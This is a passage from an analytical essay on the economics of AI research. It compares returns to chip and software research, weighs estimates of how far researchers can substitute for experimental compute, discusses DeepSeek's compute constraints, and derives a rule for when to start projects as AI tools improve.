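The results are very different if the extra effort lasts one year and then stops. The gain in software falls from 0.67 percent to 0.22 percent a year later, and to 0.07 percent the year after that, because the field is moving so fast that other researchers soon reach the same point. This fits the engineer's worry that another team might publish a better training method within months. The gain in chips fades by only about 5 percent a year, so more than half of it remains after a decade. On these figures, almost all the benefit of a year's work on software comes within the next two years, while the benefit of a year's work on chips is spread over a career.

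### From percentages to people

To estimate what one person would add to a field, the engineer needs to know how many people make up 1 percent of it. If software research employs 10,000 people and chip research 100,000, then 1 percent is 100 people in software and 1,000 in chips. Each person's contribution is the gain in the table divided by the number for that field.

In the long run, 1 percent more research effort gains five times as much in chips as in software. But if chip research employs more than five times as many people as software research, each added person gains less in chips. Few decision-makers can wait for the long run. After ten years, the gain in chips is only about twice the gain in software, so chip research can match software per person only if it employs no more than about twice as many people. Over one year, it would have to employ less than two-fifths as many.

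The number of software researchers depends on who counts as one. Forethought puts the worldwide total at perhaps hundreds of thousands, but says that the vast majority of them don't work on improving the most capable systems. For chips, Bloom and colleagues measure research spending, so their data doesn't give the number of researchers needed for the comparison. Suppose that 200,000 people work on chip research, which is an invented number. If there are 300,000 software researchers, one more person in chips would add 7.5 times as much in the long run as one more in software. But if only researchers at the leading laboratories count, and there are 10,000 of them, one more person in software would add four times as much as one more in chips.

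The broad count fits the estimates better, because the estimated returns for computer vision are based on a count of everyone who published in the field. But if a few thousand people at the leading laboratories produce most of the progress, a job among them is worth far more than the average software job. The narrow count therefore matters more for an engineer with an offer from such a laboratory, and the broad count for one with an offer from an ordinary software company.

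A funder can partly avoid counting researchers by comparing budgets. Dividing spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, gives a highly paid engineer more weight than a poorly paid one. Then 1 percent means 1 percent of a field's spending, and the thresholds of two and five apply to spending. Over ten years, a grant of a given size adds more to chips than to software only if the world spends less than about twice as much on chip research as on software research.

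### How well transistors stand in for AI chips

The estimate of 5 for returns to chip research is based on the number of transistors on ordinary processors up to 2014. AI developers care more about how much computing a dollar buys. If that grows by a factor of 1.3 a year and research effort still grows by 6.8 percent a year, the returns are 3.9. However, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also cite an estimate of about 5 based on computing per dollar, so the choice of measure may not matter much.

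The choice of whose research to count matters more. Bloom and colleagues tried several versions, in which the increase in effort ranged from 8-fold to 352-fold. The lowest figure counts a company's research only in proportion to its semiconductor patents, since even Intel had moved mostly into other areas by 2010. The highest counts only Intel and AMD. Using each version's growth rate, the returns would range from 2.6 to 7.3.

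The low end of that range is the least believable because it counts only Intel, whose research was 0.4 percent of the semiconductor total in 1971. That mostly measures the company's own growth and makes research effort across the industry appear to grow much faster than it did. Estimates that include the whole industry put returns between 4.6 and 7.3. According to Erdil and colleagues, critics still argue that the results for Moore's law change with other reasonable choices of what to count.

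A bigger problem for the engineer is that research spending also pays for equipment and materials, so doubling it means doubling the machines as well as the people. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, which lowers the returns from about 5 to about 3. The 60 percent is a guess, but some reduction is clearly right for a person who brings no new equipment. They also expect the returns to keep falling as researchers use up the easier ideas, and reduce a later figure by about a third to account for this. The same reduction would lower the 3 to about 2.

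Engineers may also run out of possible improvements. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude, or 100 times, within the current way of building chips. It could improve by about six orders of magnitude in total if chips approached Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use to erase a bit of information. Forethought estimates that software could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude. The first five would bring AI training down to the roughly 10²⁴ operations that a human needs to learn, assuming that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train. The other seven would go beyond human efficiency and are very uncertain.

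At 1.3 times a year, chips would use up their two orders of magnitude in about 18 years. Software has six times as many orders of magnitude left but improves much faster, so it would use them up in about 25 years. These dates matter because the calculation above keeps β constant, while β has to rise as a technology nears its limit. By year 18, the extra 1 percent of effort would have raised chip technology by about 3 percent. It would therefore not reach the full 5 percent unless engineers find a new way of building chips, and researchers working on one may have better prospects than the average for the field.

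### How well chess stands in for AI software

The best record of software research comes from Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted each gain in strength into the extra computing that an older version would have needed to play as well. They measured research effort by counting the test games that developers ran each day to check proposed changes.

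Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests returns of 2.4. But this shortcut works only when both have grown steadily for a long time, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to judge positions. A model that allows for such jumps gives returns of about 0.8, a third of the first estimate.

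Bloom and colleagues used the same shortcut for chips, so their estimate could be wrong in the same way. This risk is smaller because transistor counts grew very steadily for more than 40 years. For the whole economy, the shortcut and the full model gave almost the same estimates, 0.27 and 0.25.

The Stockfish data also show that extra effort may take longer to have its effect than the simple equation implies. In their version of the equation, Erdil and colleagues raise research effort to a power λ, which is below 1 when researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. For Stockfish, λ was 0.39, so 1 percent more testing sped up progress by only 0.39 percent. If AI software behaved like this and chips did not, the first-year gain in software would be 0.34 percent instead of 0.67 percent, and chips would overtake software in less than two and a half years.

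Repeating the earlier calculation with other estimates shows which of them matter:

| Returns in software | Returns in chips | Chips overtake after | Software gain after ten years | Chip gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.2 years | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 4.6 years | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 5.3 years | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1.4 | 5 | 6.2 years | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1.4 | 2 | 9.2 years | 1.4% | 1.5% |
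| 3.5 | 5 | 23 years | 3.3% | 2.0% |

When the returns in software are 1, reducing the returns in chips from 5 to 2 delays the point at which chips overtake software by only about a year. Raising the returns in software has a much larger effect. Chips take six to nine years to overtake if the returns in software are 1.4, the figure for computer vision, and software stays ahead for most of a career if they are 3.5, the figure for solvers of logic problems. Those solvers are very different from language models, so the last row is unlikely, but the row with 1.4 and 2 is about as plausible as the first. In that row the two fields are almost level after ten years, so the choice between them would depend on the number of people in each.

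Both software measures are incomplete. The count of published authors leaves out the compute that researchers use, while the count of Stockfish tests mostly measures compute and leaves out the people who thought of the changes. With a β of 1, language model efficiency can triple every year only if research effort also triples every year, and the number of researchers grows much more slowly than that. If it grew by 50 percent a year and people were all that mattered, the returns in software would be 2.7, and chips would take more than a decade to overtake software. Spending on compute has come much closer to tripling, at least at OpenAI. Returns near 1 are therefore plausible for software only if compute makes up a large part of research effort, and a new researcher without additional compute would add less than the table shows.

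## Testing whether people or compute limit software research

Software researchers need chips because they can rarely tell just by thinking whether an idea works. They have to compare a model trained with the change to one trained without it. Small tests take less compute but can mislead. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other changes help only at large scale. Training a model to reason in steps would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important once models were much larger.

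A new researcher brings ideas but also competes for the compute to test them. When compute is scarcer than ideas, better chips speed up a laboratory's software research as well as its products.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI spent its compute budget in 2024, using press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, so the $1 billion was only part of it. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between research and training, so Epoch AI added the two together, which gives $5 billion.

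Only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. Using values near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, running 60,000 chips for 125 days at $2 per chip per hour costs $360 million. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released. The documents relied on projections for the last months of 2024, so all these figures are approximate.

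Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. Experiments make up a somewhat smaller share of the operations performed than of spending, because failed jobs and waits between runs leave chips idle more often than in final runs.

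Some research compute now runs AIs that do the work of researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Adding AI researchers takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments.

Budgets like these show that laboratories value experiments highly, but more people, choosing their experiments more carefully, might still achieve the same with less compute.

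### How far people can replace compute

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the constant-elasticity formula, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α is the importance of compute, and ρ sets how easily labour replaces it. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is below 0, σ is below 1, and each input limits how much progress the other can produce.

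Suppose the weights are equal, ρ is −0.4, and a laboratory gets ten times the labour but no more compute. Then L^ρ is 10^−0.4, or about 0.40. The average of 1 (for compute) and 0.40 (for labour) is 0.70, and 0.70 to the power of −2.5 is 2.4, so ten times the labour makes progress only 2.4 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks towards zero, which leaves 0.5 to the power of −2.5. Without more compute, progress can therefore never be more than 5.7 times as fast as today.

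| ρ | σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rows differ greatly in the last column but hardly at all in the column for twice the labour. With equal weights, 1 percent more labour speeds up progress by about 0.5 percent whatever ρ is. An engineer choosing a job therefore needs to know only the weight, while a laboratory that expects AI to multiply its research labour a hundredfold also needs to know ρ.

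Forethought treats compute's weight as less important than ρ and sets it at 0.5 throughout, but the weight has a large effect on the ceilings. Raising it to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

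Their method uses prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that wants to keep its costs down will respond by using more compute per researcher. The size of the response reveals the elasticity:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.7, compute per researcher rises fivefold. Each unit costs a tenth as much, so the company now spends half as much on compute per researcher as before. If σ is 2, compute per researcher rises a hundredfold and spending on it rises tenfold. In the data, wages took a falling share of spending as compute got cheaper, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. That would make people and compute easy to exchange.

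Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which they took to be its research compute divided by its training compute. Models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each of these large experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies kept paying for them. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional researchers would add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

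If labour and compute have equal weights, ten times the labour makes progress 4.6 times as fast at an elasticity of 2.58, and no faster at an elasticity of zero. Both estimates held up in every check that Whitfill and Wu tried, so the answer depends on the choice of input.

The estimate for large experiments rests on the weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, and once the calculation allows for training compute, only the number of employees varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. The ratio also looks doubtful, since Epoch AI's later figures imply that OpenAI spent nine times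 as much on other research compute as on final runs, but an error of the same size in every year would not affect the result.

Other problems affect both estimates. The employee counts include operations and product staff. Reliable wage data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and the other wage figures come from job advertisements, news reports and salary websites. The model also treats all researchers as equally good.

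The estimate for raw compute also has a flaw. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, and nobody has produced a better estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper from October, still says only that experimental compute "could be a strong complement" to researchers.

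### The argument over how much compute matters

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that compute is probably a strong bottleneck. Among the fields of software it compares, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each by a factor of about three to four a year. It would be a strange coincidence if the two were unrelated. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025, so the same pattern would appear if people mattered as much as compute.

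Epoch AI also cites a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. Forethought doubts that this figure applies to AI research. Such studies usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of workers to equipment, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, because companies reorganise their work to suit whatever has become plentiful. Finally, AI researchers learn a great deal from small models, which have little equivalent in, say, a washing machine factory.

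An elasticity of 0.7 also implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Forethought considers any ceiling below ten times implausible, because unlimited excellent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and speed up every part of the code. This is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic can accept the low ceiling.

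Epoch AI also argued that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated parts of research without dramatically speeding it up. This argument has become weaker now that AI has helped speed up research at Anthropic.

The main disagreement is whether progress depends on large experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of performance, so the supply of experiments grows even if the supply of chips is fixed. Sceptics reply that useful experiments have to be close in size to the best current models, which keep growing. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress. But the leading laboratories may have kept the number they run steady by spending more, and Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle this.

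The case for a strong bottleneck fails if the scarce input is raw compute, so the sceptic has to argue that it is large experiments. The formula treats compute and staff the same way, so with ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, unlimited compute could speed up the research of a fixed staff by at most 5.7 times. The compute used to train notable models has grown about two million-fold in a decade. If experimental compute had grown anything like as fast, and research staff much more slowly, more compute would have become almost worthless years ago, yet laboratories are still buying as much as they can.

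Gundlach and colleagues found that most gains came from changes that help mainly in large training runs, which seems to favour the sceptic. However, they detected the largest of these gains by training very small models at several sizes and following the trend. A laboratory could screen many ideas this way, though it would miss any whose benefits appear only above a certain size. Epoch AI gives a more basic reason for doubt. If ways to make large gains with little compute were easy to find, researchers would probably have found them already.

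Better researchers may also loosen the limit in a way that more researchers can't. The economic estimates count workers without measuring their ability. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a company whose employees all matched its best one with a company whose employees all matched its median one. Their median guess was that the first would progress six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the average researcher's value is a poor guide to an exceptional researcher's.

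The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could bring a gain equivalent to 100,000 times the training compute within a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* expects strong bottlenecks but still gives something similar about a 15 percent chance. The dispute matters less than it appears to for decisions about the next few years, because ten times the labour speeds up progress 2.8 to 3.2 times in Forethought's preferred range and 2.4 times if ρ is −0.4.

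### DeepSeek and other laboratories short of chips

Chinese laboratories offer a practical test, because they employ talented researchers but have far fewer chips than American ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek still came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

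With equal weights in the formula, a laboratory with a tenth of the experimental compute needs ten times the labour to progress at the same pace if ρ is 0, and about 81 times if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −0.4, no amount of labour is enough. DeepSeek doesn't have ten times OpenAI's staff, so either its researchers are far more productive or it has saved compute in some other way.

Epoch AI finds little reason to expect DeepSeek's researchers to be more productive than those at its larger rivals. Google and OpenAI, which have far more compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, the rules for scaling them and the first reasoning models, though DeepSeek did invent a way to reduce the memory that models need when answering and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Early-career researchers also earn more at OpenAI and Anthropic, around $350,000 a year, compared with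 $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying explains more of the catching up. Laboratories learn from publications, gossip and people who change jobs, and sometimes just from knowing that something is possible. A small academic team came fairly close to matching DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information about how it worked. But companies with plenty of compute can copy too, and a copier still has to complete its own training run while the leader moves on.

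Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, favours the follower more. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. A laboratory that uses it partly relies on the compute its rival used for experiments and training. DeepSeek's success is therefore weaker evidence that talent replaces compute than many people thought.

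DeepSeek's plans in 2026 support the same conclusion. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Huawei's chips had worked for refining a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chips still struggled with the harder work of training. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report that the company planned to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that they would be the core hardware.

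Moving training to unfamiliar chips takes engineering time that DeepSeek could spend on better algorithms. A company that believed its talent could replace compute would have less reason to do this. But DeepSeek also has to plan for export controls, which mean it can't count on buying American chips, so we can't tell from its plans how much it values having more compute.

### How a laboratory can find out for itself

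The easiest method is to infer each input's value from its share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a laboratory minimises its costs, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1 percent. If an extra dollar bought more research when spent on compute than on wages, the laboratory would move money from wages to compute until both uses bought the same amount. Each input's price is then proportional to what one more unit of it adds. Multiplying both by the amount used shows that spending on each input is proportional to its contribution, so the shares match. The proof assumes constant returns, meaning that doubling every input doubles research effort.

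Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that compute made up 59 percent of Anthropic's research spending if all of its other spending went on research, and 74 percent if only half did. One percent more researchers, without more compute, would then add between 0.26 and 0.41 percent to research effort.

This changes the earlier comparison between software and chips, which assumed 1 percent more of every input. If a laboratory adds only people, the gains in software shrink to between 26 and 41 percent of those in that table. The gains in chips shrink to 60 percent, if Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill are right about how much of chip research is human thinking. The gains from adding 1 percent to the chip workforce then overtake those from adding 1 percent to the software workforce after roughly 1.3 to 2.6 years, instead of 4.2.

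Cost shares can mislead. A laboratory that can't get all the chips it wants at the going price will spend less on them than they are worth to it, so the share understates the value of compute. Staff costs include people who do no research. The method also assumes that the laboratory has balanced its budget well, so a research director can't use it to check this. It is more useful to an outsider, such as the engineer with two job offers. It applies only to small changes, because a budget contains no information about ρ.

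As a cheap substitute for an experiment, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The laboratory can estimate the weights from their answers, but hardly ρ. With equal weights, doubling the staff speeds up progress 1.33 times if ρ is −1 and 1.41 times if ρ is 0, and no manager can guess that precisely. The gap is wider for ten times the staff, at 1.8 versus 3.2 times, but few managers have seen their team grow tenfold with no more compute.

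Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives one such answer, from a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. This implies a weight for compute of 0.70 if ρ is 0, which is close to Anthropic's cost share, or 0.79 if ρ is −0.4. One offhand guess can't show which is right, but both give compute more weight than people. Managers also have a motive to exaggerate whichever shortage they want their superiors to fix, so it would help to ask them about other teams as well as their own.

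The most direct method is to randomly assign different amounts of staff and compute to teams, then compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues recommend it but warn that it is expensive. Much of the expense comes from the number of teams needed. If equally funded teams typically differ by a factor of two in what they achieve, and ten times the staff speeds up progress 2.4-fold, about ten teams in each group would be enough to detect the speedup. Distinguishing a 2.4-fold speedup from a 3.2-fold one would take more than 100 teams in each group, which no laboratory could spare.

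AI agents make such numbers affordable. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that charges an AI research agent for everything it does and stops its work when the money runs out. Researchers can change only the total budget and see how the results change. But agents may be limited by different things than people are. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports on an agent that repeated eight research tasks on much faster chips. The average score an automated reviewer gave its papers did not improve, going from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its poor design of experiments. A skilled human team might have made good use of the same chips.

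Trials with human teams have other weaknesses. Teams in one laboratory share their findings, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. A trial of a few months also ends before people learn to work with an unusual mix of staff and compute, so it will probably make compute look harder to replace than it is in the long run. Whoever runs the trial also has to retest the most promising results in larger training runs, because some will disappear at scale. The retesting could easily use more compute than the trial.

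## Deciding what to start now and what to leave for later AI systems

AI agents already do some of the research at leading laboratories, and next year's agents will probably do more of it, faster. Whether it makes sense to put off a long project until the tools are better depends on how long the project would take today, how fast the tools improve and how much of the work they can speed up.

### From weeks to years

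Forethought estimates the time between finding an improvement and getting better AI from it. Fine-tuning and other changes to a trained model take days to months. Training a new leading model takes about three months. New chip technology takes many months, because manufacturers have to fit it into their factories and then print a stock of chips. A new factory takes years.

These delays don't include the research that comes first. Lead times do, because they run from the start of the work to the first use of its result, so they are often much longer. OpenAI took about two years from the first design work on its Jalapeño chip to the announcement.

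Forethought argues that anyone who wants fast progress should start with the improvements that have the shortest delays, especially those to existing models. As those run out, they should move on to the next quickest, such as chip designs that a factory can make without refitting. They should also look for ways to shorten the delays, for example by finding quicker ways to build factories. Starting with the quick improvements makes sense because better AI can then help with the slow ones.

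But a laboratory that follows this order too literally will go through a period with no new gains. Suppose the easy software gains run out in three years and a new chip takes two years to develop. If the laboratory starts on the chip only when the software gains run out, it will have nothing new to use until year five. To avoid this gap, it has to start on the chip in year one, while software still looks like the better investment.

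### The waiting rule

Suppose a project would take T years with today's tools, and the tools get faster at a continuous rate g. A team that waits w years and then starts will need only T·e^(−gw) years for the work, so it finishes after

w + T·e^(−gw) years.

Waiting longer adds to the first term and shrinks the second. The total is lowest when the two effects balance, at gT·e^(−gw) = 1, so the best wait is w = ln(gT)/g. If gT is 1 or less, this formula gives zero or a negative number, and the team should start at once. If gT is more than 1, the team finishes soonest by waiting until the remaining work would take 1/g years.

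If the tools double in speed every year, g is 0.69 and 1/g is 1.44 years, so a project that would take less than about 17 months should start now. For a six-year project, gT is 4.2, so the team should wait about 2.1 years and then work for 1.4, finishing after 3.5 years instead of six. The exact start date matters little, since a team that starts after three years still finishes after 3.75.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works this out for computers. It assumes that the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months, which makes 1/g 26 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on a computer bought today would finish about three months sooner if the researchers waited a year and bought a faster one.

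In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) considered when to leave on a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. Later, faster ships may overtake travellers who leave too early, so each generation has a reason to stay at home. Kennedy called this an incentive trap, but also found a best departure date. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the result that, with growth of 1.4 percent a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the journey then takes 145 years.

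If speed grew by 1.4 percent a year, the rule would give a journey of about 70 years. A journey of 145 years would fit speed growing at half that rate. That would happen if the 1.4 percent were the growth in available energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. It is easy to make a similar mistake with AI by using the growth rate of compute or benchmark scores for g, which should be the growth rate of the speed at which the project itself gets done.

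The same length, 1/g, also applies when the deadline is fixed and the goal is to get the most out of a budget. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, found that a training run should last 1/g years, because a longer one will be outperformed by a run that starts later with better chips and methods. The limit was 3.6 years when they counted only better chips, and 1.2 years when they added better algorithms. Epoch AI later used newer rates of improvement, 3 times a year for algorithms and 1.35 times for chips, and got 8.6 months. The training time of leading language models has grown by 1.4 times a year since 2020 and at that rate would reach 8.6 months around 2027. The three-month lead time for a new model may therefore lengthen before it shortens.

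### When to start anyway

The rule assumes that a team keeps the tools it started with. That is roughly true of a computer bought for one long calculation, but a research team can switch to a better AI model whenever one comes out. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* raised the same objection about training, since developers routinely save a run's progress and can resume it on newer chips or with newer methods. Sevilla and colleagues allow for new chips in some scenarios, but assume that the training recipe stays roughly the same during a run.

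If the team can upgrade freely, starting now always gives the earliest finish. For the six-year project with tools that double in speed every year:

| Start | Finish with the first day's tools | Finish with upgrades | Working time with upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6.0 years | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| After 1 year | 4.0 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| After 2.1 years | 3.5 years | 3.1 years | 1.0 years |
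| After 3 years | 3.8 years | 3.6 years | 0.6 years |

With upgrades, the reason to wait is to save labour. A team that waits 2.1 years finishes about eight months later than one that starts now, but spends 16 fewer months on the project. Waiting is better only if the team can do something in those 16 months that is worth more than having the result eight months earlier.

Sometimes early work is valuable for what people learn from it. A team that spends two years on a difficult chip ends up with engineers who know how to design the next one. A team that waited would have better tools but might not know what to use them for. The rule also counts only the final result, while many six-year projects produce something useful in the first year. Some work also has a deadline, such as a safety test for next year's model, which is of little use if it arrives the year after.

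Finally, someone has to do the work that makes the tools faster. One engineer can treat the growth rate g as given, but an AI laboratory's own research is part of what makes AI improve. If everyone waited 2.1 years for better tools, the tools would not improve, and the six-year project would end after 8.1 years. If enough people waited that the growth rate halved, it would end after five years. A large laboratory should therefore plan with a lower g than the recent trend, at least for work that improves its own tools.

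### Steps that AI can't speed up

Waiting for better AI systems doesn't shorten the parts of a project that take the same time whatever tools are used. Materials take time to age, a factory needs months to process a batch of chips, and a robot has to run until its joints wear out before anyone knows how long they last. When such a step doesn't depend on the rest of the project, it should start first.

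Suppose a chip project needs three years of analysis, which AI can speed up, and a two-year trial of how a new material ages, which it can't. If the analysis tools double in speed every year and the team has to keep the tools it starts with, it should wait about 1.1 years to start the analysis, which will then be finished 2.5 years from now. A trial that starts now will be over by then. If the team delays the trial by 1.1 years too, the trial will end 3.1 years from now and hold up the whole project by nearly seven months.

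The physical step often has to come last, because nobody can make a chip before someone has designed it. The waiting rule then applies only to the part that AI speeds up. If half of a six-year project is physical, the best wait drops from 2.1 years to 1.1, and the project takes 5.5 years including the wait, only six months less than starting at once.

As AI speeds up everything else, the slow steps take up more of the total time. If design in that project became four times as fast, the three physical years would grow from half of the working time to 80 percent of it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the total time. The law applies to software too. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. So research that shortens a physical test or a factory's processing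 time may be worth starting now, even if it looks dull next to work on better models.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, as Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). In February the figure had been under 1 percent. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If the work Claude led had taken no staff time and the staff had spread their effort over the other 74 percent, they would have got about 35 percent more done. The real gain could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

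The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and it can't grow like that again. It also measures an input, so we can infer little from it about how much research OpenAI produced. Cunningham and colleagues think that spending on AI agents was probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

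Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In February, AI had failed every task when an Epoch researcher tried to hand over his own job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the employee standard, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Benchmarks with a right answer are unlikely to reveal these weaknesses, which are serious in a researcher.

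Other evidence suggests that AI systems have greater research ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, of decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

Anthropic's technical staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR also noted that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

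Even a true fourfold gain in people's productivity would not make research four times as fast, because experiments still need compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's estimate implied closer to 40 times. Much of this gap comes from the earlier dispute about compute. Under the formula in the previous section, with equal weights for labour and compute, doubling the pace takes about five times the labour if ρ is −0.4 and about 40 times if ρ is −0.96.

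In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is the most useful figure for the waiting rule because it describes research as a whole. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. If research became at most twice as fast over the next 18 months, 1/g is at least 26 months, which was its value for the Arizona astronomers' computers.

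On that figure, a project that would take two years today should start now, including the chip job in the engineer's first offer. Even a four-year project would finish only about six months sooner by waiting the ideal length of time, and only if a team that started now couldn't upgrade along the way. But the recent rate may be higher than the 18-month average, since most of the growth in Claude's share of the work came after February 2026.

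### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

All this would change if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call it a self-sustaining acceleration when progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. To see how close AI is to this, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. One ECI point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

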